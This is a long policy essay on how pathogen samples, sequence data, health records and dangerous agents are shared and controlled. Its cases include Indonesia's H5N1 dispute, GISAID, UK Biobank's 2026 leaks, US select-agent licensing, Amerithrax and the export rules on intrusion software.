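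The more serious charge against Indonesia's refusal to share samples was about safety. Laboratories check each new H5N1 virus for mutations that would let it pass easily between people. Since the start of 2006, most human cases, and most clusters in which one person had probably infected another, had been in Indonesia. Garrett and Fidler called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous" because the missing samples were the ones most likely to give early warning of a pandemic. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if that warning had come late.

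The fact that no H5N1 pandemic followed does not show that withholding samples was safe, because nobody could have known the outcome in 2007. The critics are right about that, but their argument is weaker when they treat surveillance and vaccine supply as separate matters to be settled one after the other. Experts had pointed out the shortage of vaccine for poor countries before 2006, and little had changed. Indonesia put the shortage on the agenda within months by withholding samples that others needed for surveillance.

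Both sides had political interests at stake. According to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*, the minister's campaign was partly meant to show voters at home that she was standing up to powerful foreigners, and Western governments were anxious not to set a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail".

### Capture without leakage

In guidance issued in March 2005, WHO had promised that viruses would not go outside its network of reference laboratories without permission from the country or laboratory that had supplied them. Indonesia had not given permission for the Australian company to have its virus, so the network had broken its own rule. The dispute was about this breach of trust, not the risk of misuse, because the network itself controlled access to the samples and the virus had gone to a vaccine maker.

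It is harder to say whether the network had been captured. Throughout, it continued to serve its stated purpose of detecting dangerous strains and helping the world prepare for them. Vaccine supply was uneven mostly because of who could pay and where the factories were, which the laboratories did not control. The broken promise and the patents are better evidence of capture. A company was able to use a virus without its supplier's agreement, and people with access to the samples tried to gain private rights over viruses that others had shared for a common purpose. The suppliers had no way of seeing either happen. A system that controls access can come to serve some members more than others in this way, even if nobody intends it to.

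The case also shows that a trust network cannot always enforce its rules by threatening to exclude members. Indonesia had concluded that it was getting very little from membership and had already stopped taking part, and the other members wanted it back. A network that depends on its members for material has to keep persuading them to supply it. It can lose its most important supplier first, because a country with an outbreak has both the samples everyone wants and the strongest grievance.

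The supplier loses its power, though, once others can get the pathogen elsewhere. In 2016 Brazil's benefit-sharing laws held up foreign access to Zika virus samples. The negotiations became pointless when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts. Indonesia's position was stronger than Brazil's because it had so many of the world's human cases. Someone who holds a secret software flaw loses power in much the same way when others discover it independently.

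### What the 2011 framework changed

After four years of talks, WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal ones. The framework replaced the old custom with two standard contracts. According to *Navigating the policy landscape*, one governs transfers between laboratories inside the network, and the other is a binding agreement between WHO and any outside body, such as a vaccine company, that receives a sample.

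Vaccine manufacturers that sign the second contract typically promise WHO at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, either donated or reserved at an affordable price, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. Companies that use the network also owe a combined annual contribution of $28 million. WHO's *Virus sharing* describes a public website that records each transfer of a covered virus and its test results, so a country can now look up where its samples have gone.

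The framework addresses Indonesia's complaint about openness fairly well and its complaint about fairness in part. Indonesia got less than it wanted on sovereignty. It had asked to approve each commercial use, but a national centre now agrees in advance that its viruses may go to laboratories outside the network on the standard terms. The obligations are also uneven. Companies sign contracts, but the framework itself is a resolution, not a treaty, so a government that withholds a virus breaks no contract.

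WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023) reports that $282.9 million had been received by June 2023 and that companies had paid at least 97% of what they owed for each year from 2013 to 2021. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the total has since reached $350 million and the scheme has supported 86 countries. The scheme pays for things like laboratory training and surveillance, and keeps part of the money in reserve for a pandemic.

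The promised vaccine is harder to value. WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic production. In 2023 the share was about 10%, which WHO put at more than 420 million doses, enough for one dose for roughly one person in twenty worldwide. That is far more than poor countries could count on in 2007, but nobody has yet had to deliver any of it, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. The promise will be tested when a government has to let a tenth of a vaccine factory's output leave the country while its own citizens are waiting. WHO has now signed more than 100 of the outside contracts, though that count includes universities and makers of diagnostic tests. At the end of 2022, only 44% of the 32 vaccine and antiviral manufacturers on its list had signed one.

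There is less evidence that countries share more readily. WHO's tracking system appears to have recorded 1,492 items of covered material between December 2012 and June 2023. Over the last 18 months of that period, 104 countries made 328 shipments with help from a WHO fund, but these included seasonal influenza, which the framework does not cover. The most relevant figure is the proportion of countries with human cases of animal influenza that sent the viruses to the network, which was 80% in 2021 and 57% (four of seven) in 2022. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but they show that some countries with cases still do not send their viruses.

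Anne Huvos, who runs the framework's secretariat, calls it the only functioning global system of its kind for public health. She has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name another. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO has bargained with companies as forcefully as poorer countries had hoped. One weakness is that the contracts apply to physical samples but not to genetic sequences, so a company that can work from a sequence has less need to sign. Another is that disputes over benefit-sharing have spread to seasonal influenza. IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, complains that some countries have delayed or stopped sending viruses because of their own benefit-sharing laws.

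### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 raised the same questions about a virus that the influenza framework did not cover. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but put off its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The agreement cannot take effect without the annex. Negotiators have held nine formal rounds since July 2025 without agreeing, and in May 2026 governments gave them another year. The ninth round ended on 13 November, with delegates reporting considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March, and negotiators aim to finish before the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, in May 2027.

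The annex would extend the bargain struck over influenza to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and would cover sequences as well as samples. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that the two main proposals, one from African countries and one from the European Union, have much in common. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and legally binding contracts for users. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so people could trace it back to the country and laboratory it came from.

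The African and European proposals differ over who holds the material. Under the African proposal, samples and raw data would stay with national or regional institutions, and a manufacturer would have to accept their terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European proposal would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. European governments fear that requiring full contracts from everyone at the earliest stage of research would slow the work and drive scientists to get their material elsewhere. At the opening of the ninth round, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, replied that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

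Governments still disagree about whether countries should have a duty to share samples. Many richer countries want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen and then supply samples on request. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since their scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes a delegate from a developing country who refused to accept any obligation to share while rich countries objected to contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Indonesia made the same argument in 2007, and Ramakrishnan reports that it now has wide support.

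James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that both sides are wrong to bargain over access to pathogens. Access gives weak leverage, he says, because a company can often get a pathogen from another source, and it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence went into a product. He would instead impose the duty to share benefits when a company seeks approval to sell a vaccine, since governments control that step whatever the vaccine was made from. The Zika episode supports his point about weak leverage. However, the regulators with the most power over manufacturers work for rich countries, and his proposal would require them to use that power for the benefit of people in other countries. Pakistan's delegate took a different view of access in November, saying that finding a virus somewhere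 is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably.

### Viruses sent from Winnipeg to Wuhan

Except for influenza viruses, laboratories still usually obtain dangerous viruses by asking other laboratories for them. For example, on 31 March 2019 Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg sent the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China samples of Ebola and henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah. The institute had requested the samples, and the Canadian laboratory's managers had approved the transfer. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the laboratory, has maintained that the shipment complied with Canadian law and the laboratory's own procedures.

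Emails released under Canada's access-to-information law show how much the decision to send the material to Wuhan depended on personal ties. The Winnipeg laboratory's scientific director asked why the group in Wuhan needed it and how his staff knew them. A colleague explained that the request had come through a collaboration with Xiangguo Qiu, a scientist at the laboratory known for her part in developing an Ebola treatment, who had also helped train staff in Wuhan.

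In July 2019 the agency removed Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng, from the laboratory where they worked. It said in 2020 that its investigation of the couple was unrelated to the shipment, and it dismissed them in January 2021. Documents that the government published in February 2024 include an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service that Qiu had deliberately passed knowledge and materials to China for its government's benefit and her own, and had lied about her ties to Chinese institutions. Qiu had denied involvement in Chinese government programmes. When the documents came out, no court had tested the service's conclusions and neither scientist had been charged. There is no evidence for a further allegation that the shipment was connected to the origin of Covid-19, and the viruses in it were not coronaviruses.

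The people in charge of the samples chose to send them, so the transfer was not a leak. If the intelligence service is right, the weak point was the vouching, because the person through whom Winnipeg knew the recipient had undisclosed reasons to want the relationship to flourish, and her managers had few independent ways of checking it. Openwall guards against a milder form of this problem by requiring anyone who vouches from outside its private list to have no tie to the applicant. A laboratory could ask the same of whoever assesses a request for a virus, although in a field this small it may struggle to find someone who knows the recipient well and has never worked with them.

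## Databases open to verified researchers

A scientist who needs only a virus's genetic sequence rarely has to know anyone at the laboratory that sequenced it. Several large databases admit strangers who register with their real name and employer. Each user accepts written terms and receives a personal login, which the database's operators can later revoke. Registration takes much less effort than finding someone to vouch for each user, so one database can serve tens of thousands of people. However, the operators may know little about any of them beyond what they wrote on a form.

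### Why laboratories chose GISAID

The Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID) opened its database in 2008, while Indonesia was still withholding bird flu samples. Scientists could already deposit sequences in open databases such as the US government's GenBank, but anyone could download them anonymously, with no obligation to the depositor. A laboratory that collected viruses during an outbreak risked having a better-equipped foreign group publish an analysis first.

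GISAID lets contributors keep their rights in the data. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. They may share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms. Many laboratories found these terms attractive, and Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* describes GISAID as the largest database of viral sequences by volume. Most of its sequences are not especially dangerous, and GISAID restricts them mainly so that laboratories will keep contributing. A leak harms GISAID by breaking its promise to those laboratories.

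### How users lose access

GISAID issues each login to one person, who may not share it. Some users sign a second agreement for a data feed, which automatically supplies new sequences for uses such as a public dashboard of virus variants. GISAID audits how people use the data and can suspend a login or end a feed.

GISAID could easily trace one leak because it had marked the data. In *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), it told a user that it had added data with "inimitable attributes" to their feed. When restricted data turned up among people with no login, GISAID could identify the source feed from these marks.

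GISAID ended the feeds of that user and three others, and gave its reasons in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026).

| User | GISAID's reason for ending the feed |
|---|---|
| An evolutionary biologist | Shared the login, and data from the feed reached people who had not accepted the terms |
| The developers of a dashboard of coronavirus lineages | Kept drawing on the feed while leaving the dashboard out of date for long periods |
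| The developer of a dashboard of variants | Promised to show only aggregate data, but let anonymous users download details of over 17 million viruses |
| The developer of software that displays viral family trees | Made regional data packages that few people still downloaded |

GISAID says these people lost only their feeds and could still use the database like anyone else. If its account is right, the first and third users broke rules that almost any restricted database would have. The fourth apparently broke no rules. GISAID says it offered to prepare the files for all 56 of that developer's trees but never received the details it needed. It also accuses several of the users of misrepresenting what happened, but it does not name them in the statement, so its account is hard for outsiders to check.

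Complaints about GISAID's decisions go back years. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021) reports that a dozen scientists described an opaque process for getting access and unexplained interruptions afterwards. Some had received threatening legal letters or angry phone calls after breaking the ban on resharing. Another version of the article, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, says that a researcher named Hinrichs asked for a data feed. She did not get one, and she also lost access to two convenient bulk files. She then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, and her family trees of the virus fell behind. A dozen people are a tiny share of GISAID's users, but the others may have had reason to keep quiet, since they needed the data too.

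The most prominent suspension came in March 2023. Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to the first cases of Covid-19. An international group found the data, saw evidence that the market had held mammals, and published a report. GISAID (2023) told the group by email that it had temporarily suspended their logins after complaints about how they had used the data. It restored the logins within about a day, after the group replied, and called this a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). One member of the group said they had sent GISAID proof that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team.

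François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested a motive, according to The Hindu. GISAID had worked hard to win the trust of China's disease-control agency, and might value keeping it as a contributor more than getting one analysis published sooner. This was speculation, but GISAID does have an incentive to favor contributors. A contributor that feels wronged can stop sharing, as Indonesia did with its samples, while a suspended user can't get much of the data anywhere else. A database operator in that position will tend to side with contributors in a dispute, even when the public would benefit more from the analysis.

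### Nobody above the gatekeeper

A suspended GISAID user has few options. *control issues* (2023), an investigation by *Science*, found that the registered association in Munich that runs GISAID does not have to publish annual reports or accounts. Members of GISAID's scientific advisory council and technical group said that these bodies rarely met. The investigation also raised questions about the background of Peter Bogner, the former film-studio executive who co-founded GISAID and led it. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the *South China Morning Post* (2023) that it was hard to trust an organisation that acted in "secretive and punitive" ways.

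GISAID replied that its donors require regular reporting and carry out their own checks. It admitted that its governance had not adapted in time, because it was focused on handling a huge volume of sequences during the pandemic. It now has a Compliance Board, whose speaker is Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency. GISAID's *Governance & Expertise* assigns the board to review major agreements and possible misuse of data. The developers of the out-of-date dashboard appealed to this board, which upheld GISAID's decision, citing the principle of equal treatment.

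The board is better than no appeal at all, but it belongs to the organisation whose decisions it reviews, and one published ruling is too little evidence to judge its independence. Donors can threaten to withdraw money, but that is a poor way to settle whether GISAID treated one scientist fairly. GISAID still maintains that access should be "verifiable, rather than anonymous", and that critics who want anonymous access would override the choice of the laboratories that supplied the data. This is a good defence of registration, but it does not explain why the same organisation should write the terms, investigate suspected breaches and hear the appeals.

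### A gate for one dangerous study

In October 2025 *Science* published a study of whether AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The contributors listed in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* include employees of companies such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which could use the results to improve their screening. Publishing everything would have helped people trying to evade the software, but publishing only the conclusions would have left other scientists unable to check them.

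The authors placed the sensitive data and methods with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the terms when the study came out. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by potential for harm, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. Microsoft pays for the scheme through an endowment to IBBIS.

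IBBIS asks about the purpose of each request as well as the person making it, and can limit someone's access to a lower tier. Few people need this material, so experts can read every application, which would be impossible for GISAID. The terms also provide for releasing material that is no longer hazardous, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

The endowment partly solves Dixit's problem of the paid gatekeeper. IBBIS does not depend on fees from applicants, who might otherwise expect leniency, and does not have to ask Microsoft for money every year. But Microsoft led the study, and another contributor, Tessa Alexanian, works for IBBIS. A scientist who suspects that the study is wrong must therefore request the evidence from an organisation that helped produce it. An outside reviewer for refused requests would remove most of that concern at little cost. The scheme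 also cannot recall data from someone who has broken the agreement, so much depends on the committee's first decision.

### Grading biological data by risk

IBBIS grades the output of a single study. Two proposals from early 2026, compared in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, would apply similar grading across biology. A policy article in *Science*, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", covers the data used to train biological models, and NTI's framework covers the finished tools.

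The researchers who proposed the Pathogen Data Board have drawn up five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with its own technical restrictions. A dataset's level depends on how much it is expected to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Ordinary biological data would stay open. GISAID, by contrast, puts every sequence behind the same login, whether it comes from a mild seasonal flu or a lethal bird flu.

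*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out NTI's plan, based on interviews with more than 20 experts. NTI wants to grade tools by risk and balance security against fair access for legitimate users. It says that controlling access also makes a tool's other safeguards more useful, because users have less opportunity to remove them. Some AI companies apply similar identity checks to users of their most capable models.

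Yassif, also of NTI, thinks data controls should have tiers but considers it an open question whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or much more. A narrow rule would burden few scientists but might miss data from which a model could learn the same things indirectly. A broad rule would add thousands of applicants, leading to more carelessness and more work for reviewers. She mainly has in mind the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, which is sensible because nobody can recall every copy of data that is already public.

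### How often vetted users leak

None of these schemes has published a leak rate. The best available substitute comes from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers. The data are private but would not help anyone build a weapon. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used them, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

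UK Biobank vets its users more thoroughly than GISAID does. An institution must have a record of genuine health research, and its researchers must pass background and sanctions checks. The institution then signs a contract that forbids sharing the data and reports every year on its compliance. Before releasing data, UK Biobank removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers.

Most of the known leaks were accidents. Journals often require scientists to publish the code behind their results, and some uploaded participants' data along with it. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), UK Biobank's chief executive writes that the organisation first found such data online in 2022. It later introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and daily searches of code-sharing sites. Rocher and Morley, citing an investigation by the *Guardian*,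 count at least 80 legal notices demanding the removal of material. One exposed file covered more than 400,000 participants.

If those 80 notices are spread over the four years after 2022, they come to about 0.09% per researcher per year, or 900 in a million. That is nearly four times the highest rate Grimes derived from exposed conspiracies. In the formula used earlier, it gives a group of 60 people a 24% chance of a leak over five years. The true rate was probably higher. Many of the 22,000 did not hold data for the whole period, and in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), the privacy campaign group medConfidential claims that UK Biobank sends legal notices only when it cannot identify the uploader. If so, the count leaves out leaks that a known researcher quickly removed. But several notices may concern one mistake, and people handling something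 they know is dangerous would presumably take more care.

Collins told participants in March 2026 that there was no cause for concern. On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff found over 160 relevant listings, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). Most offered help with analysis or summaries that were already public, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

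In two of the three cases, the hospital blamed someone who had never been vetted. The Second Xiangya Hospital said a postgraduate had used a registered colleague's login, and Tongji Hospital said a temporary employee had done much the same. UK Biobank had checked the account holder's identity, but that check could not establish who was using the account. The same weakness appears in GISAID's case against the evolutionary biologist. Since 2024 most researchers had been able to work with the data only on UK Biobank's own online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. They could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

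UK Biobank traced the listings quickly, even from a screenshot, because the coded participant numbers in a dataset show which project received it. But the numbers identify only a project, and UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals' own explanations, which it could not verify. In the remaining case, a screenshot pointed to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank could not yet explain the mismatch when it banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, and it said it might reconsider. Marked copies make *q*, the chance of tracing a leak, much higher, but the wrong suspect can still be banned.

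They also help only after someone has noticed the leak. The independent expert who reviewed the case found that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all the listings and that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip. These sellers had advertised on a public website, and someone selling hazardous data to a single buyer would be much harder to notice.

Banning an institution also does not remove the copies it already has. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data under the old system, and about 700 of them had not confirmed that they deleted it after their contracts ended. Exclusion is a weak threat to an institution that has finished its research, as it is to a member about to retire. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that reviewing people before they get access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long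 as they hold the data.

Unlike GISAID, UK Biobank had to answer to public authorities. It reported the listings to the data-protection and charity regulators, and a minister made a statement to Parliament. UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April at the government's request, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some complained that they would miss deadlines for theses or funded projects. In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the department expects of organisations that give approved users access to such data.

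UK Biobank now plans to check every file before it leaves the platform. Doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system for 2027. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was keeping the data on the platform, because the old arrangement had a weakness "built on trust". UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* (2026) proposed reopening in stages from September, at first with no downloads, but the reopening was delayed. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a security company had approved the platform by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the health-data authorities.

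Only researchers and institutions that have completed their training, filed their annual reports and met their obligations to delete data will regain access. This gives UK Biobank some leverage over the missing copies held by institutions that want to return. It has a contractual right to audit the others, but had not yet used it widely when the listings appeared.

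## Formal licensing and its own leaks

UK Biobank can ban an institution that mishandles its data, but only a state can make it a crime to hold something without permission. The United States began to control dangerous microbes this way after Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria by post in May 1995.

Harris paid the American Type Culture Collection $300 for three vials of plague bacteria. He inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing laboratory in Ohio and used its certification without permission, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. He pestered the collection's staff about his order until they became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials in his glove compartment. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that no federal law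 restricted possession of the bacterium, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for claiming that his employer wanted it. He received 18 months' probation. The samples had lost much of their potency.

The National Select Agent Registry's *Mail-order plague* explains that in 1995 laboratories could exchange hazardous biological material within the United States without a licence and without reporting it. Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers. The Federal Select Agent Program's official history, *Bioterrorism*, shows that controls on possession and use came only after the anthrax letters of 2001.

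### What a licence requires

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Under the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a laboratory applies with details of its site, the agents it wants, the people who will handle them and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before work can start. The certificate covers one site and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who works on site and answers for its compliance.

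Everyone who could get hold of an agent needs individual approval, which depends on an FBI check of electronic records. The U.S. Code automatically disqualifies some people, including those convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and most nationals of countries the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. Officials can also refuse anyone an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

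A records check can find only what somebody has recorded. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, a laboratory must therefore also assess each person's suitability before and after granting access. Its staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could make access unsafe. Like a trust network, this system relies on what people know about each other, and it is weaker if colleagues stay silent.

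Officials must approve each transfer in advance, and the recipient must already hold a certificate for that agent. The approval expires after 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert the authorities if the package is more than 48 hours late. Under these rules, Harris could not have used his employer's general certification, because the laboratory would have needed a certificate for plague and officials would have had to approve the order.

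Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any relevant records, including the inventory, which shows who took material out of storage and when. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release, even if they recover the material.

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Possessing an agent without registration, or sending one to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered, carries up to five years in prison. Someone who fails the automatic checks and still possesses an agent faces up to ten years.

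These penalties change the price of a leak. If punishment would cost a leaker *L*, the earlier condition for keeping quiet becomes

*g* < *q* × (*δV*/(1 − *δ*) + *L*).

In the earlier example, exclusion alone deterred bribes of up to $90,000 when one leak in ten was traced. A $250,000 fine would raise that limit to $115,000. If the leaker would also pay $5 million to avoid prison, the limit would rise to $615,000. The threat of prison also works on people who are about to retire. But *q* multiplies the whole sum, so even severe penalties deter little if the authorities rarely catch anyone.

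Published law can also contain mistakes. From 2005 to 2019 the criminal provision on unregistered possession cited the wrong sections of the regulations, so it did not cover agents that threaten only human health, such as Ebola and ricin. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for this reason. Congress corrected the law the following year, whereas a trust network could have corrected a similar mistake in its rules by email.

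### A year of reports

The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in its annual report for 2024, its most recent full set.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused after the FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
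| Releases reported | 273 |

A newer summary from the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) covers only the paperwork after inspections. Officials completed 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding.

A release is any event that exposes someone at work to an agent or lets the agent past the primary barrier meant to contain it. This can include a bite from an infected animal, a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and is seldom a leak to an adversary. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. In a hospital laboratory, for example, staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contains a listed microbe. None of the releases made anyone ill.

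Losses are more relevant to leakage, because a loss means a laboratory cannot account for some of its material. The programme referred all nine to the FBI. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. That explanation is probably right in most cases, but a thief would have reason to make a theft look like a clerical error.

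Someone with access to a living culture could steal a trace of it and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials. Such a theft could go unnoticed, so the absence of reported thefts does not show that none occurred.

The two departments must report these incidents to Congress every year, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains. According to Judicial Watch, an activist group that publishes government records, the report for 2018 listed eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts, and the FBI found no criminal link in the losses. The rise from 193 releases to 273 could mean that laboratories had become more careless or better at reporting.

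### Insiders with permission

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

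The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) relies partly on genetic evidence. In a passage quoted by the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), the department says investigators had "conclusively determined" that the spores came from a batch Ivins had created and maintained in a flask labelled RMR-1029. Investigators found four mutations in the mailed anthrax and tested 947 samples from laboratory collections for them. Eight had all four, according to CIDRAP's *NRC*. Seven reportedly came from the flask, and the eighth, from another laboratory, was said to descend from it.

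The FBI asked the National Academies to review this science. Their committee agreed that the bureau had identified the strain correctly but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). Somebody had grown the spores at least once more after taking material from the flask, so the flask was not the immediate source. The FBI replied that it had always relied on the whole investigation. Like the coded numbers in UK Biobank's data, the mutations could help identify a source but not the person responsible.

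If the FBI was right, the leak came from someone whose job was to handle anthrax. In 2001 federal licensing covered only transfers, so the case does not show that the present system failed. But the FBI check introduced afterwards screens mainly for problems such as convictions and immigration violations, and would be a weak defence against a respected scientist with a clean record. The suitability reviews introduced in 2012 for Tier 1 agents are better suited to that problem.

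Exploit code has leaked in a similar way. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer.

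In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that he admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, according to CyberScoop.

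No trust network could have punished Williams this severely, and the sentence may deter others. But the punishment did not return the exploits to the company's control, and by then he had been selling them for years. His seniority would also have helped him in a trust network, where members tend to trust people who have been around a long time.

### Approved by mistake and approved on purpose

Under a licensing system, a hazardous artifact can also reach the wrong place without anyone stealing it. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that killed spores with radiation and supplied them to laboratories developing detection equipment. By July the Pentagon had found that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about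 a decade, though nobody fell ill.

Dead spores are not a controlled agent, so Dugway had not needed approval to send them and the recipients had not needed to register. The system of certificates and transfer forms depended on a laboratory test that could miss a few live spores. In 2017 the government tightened the rules, and a laboratory must now validate its method for killing an agent and include a signed certificate with each shipment of the killed material. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, had reported in 2016 that the programme initially identified ten incidents of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. The GAO found 11 more that the programme had missed, even though reporting was compulsory.

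Between 1985 and 1989 the American Type Culture Collection, which later supplied Harris, sent Iraqi universities and ministries bacteria that included anthrax and the species that makes botulinum toxin. A 1994 Senate Banking Committee report found that the US Department of Commerce had licensed the shipments. Iraq later chose one of the collection's anthrax strains for its biological weapons programme, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion.

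The recipients had plausible civilian reasons for wanting the cultures, since anthrax also infects livestock and health ministries need reference strains. But the US government was also supporting Iraq in its war with Iran, and Iraq was known to be using chemical weapons. The licence recorded who would receive each culture but could not show who would use it five years later. A trust network might have made the same mistake, since scientists commonly sent strains abroad on request, but a government refusal would have bound every American supplier.

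### What licensing costs defenders

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Its members were worried about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. The definition covered software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The controls applied to the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

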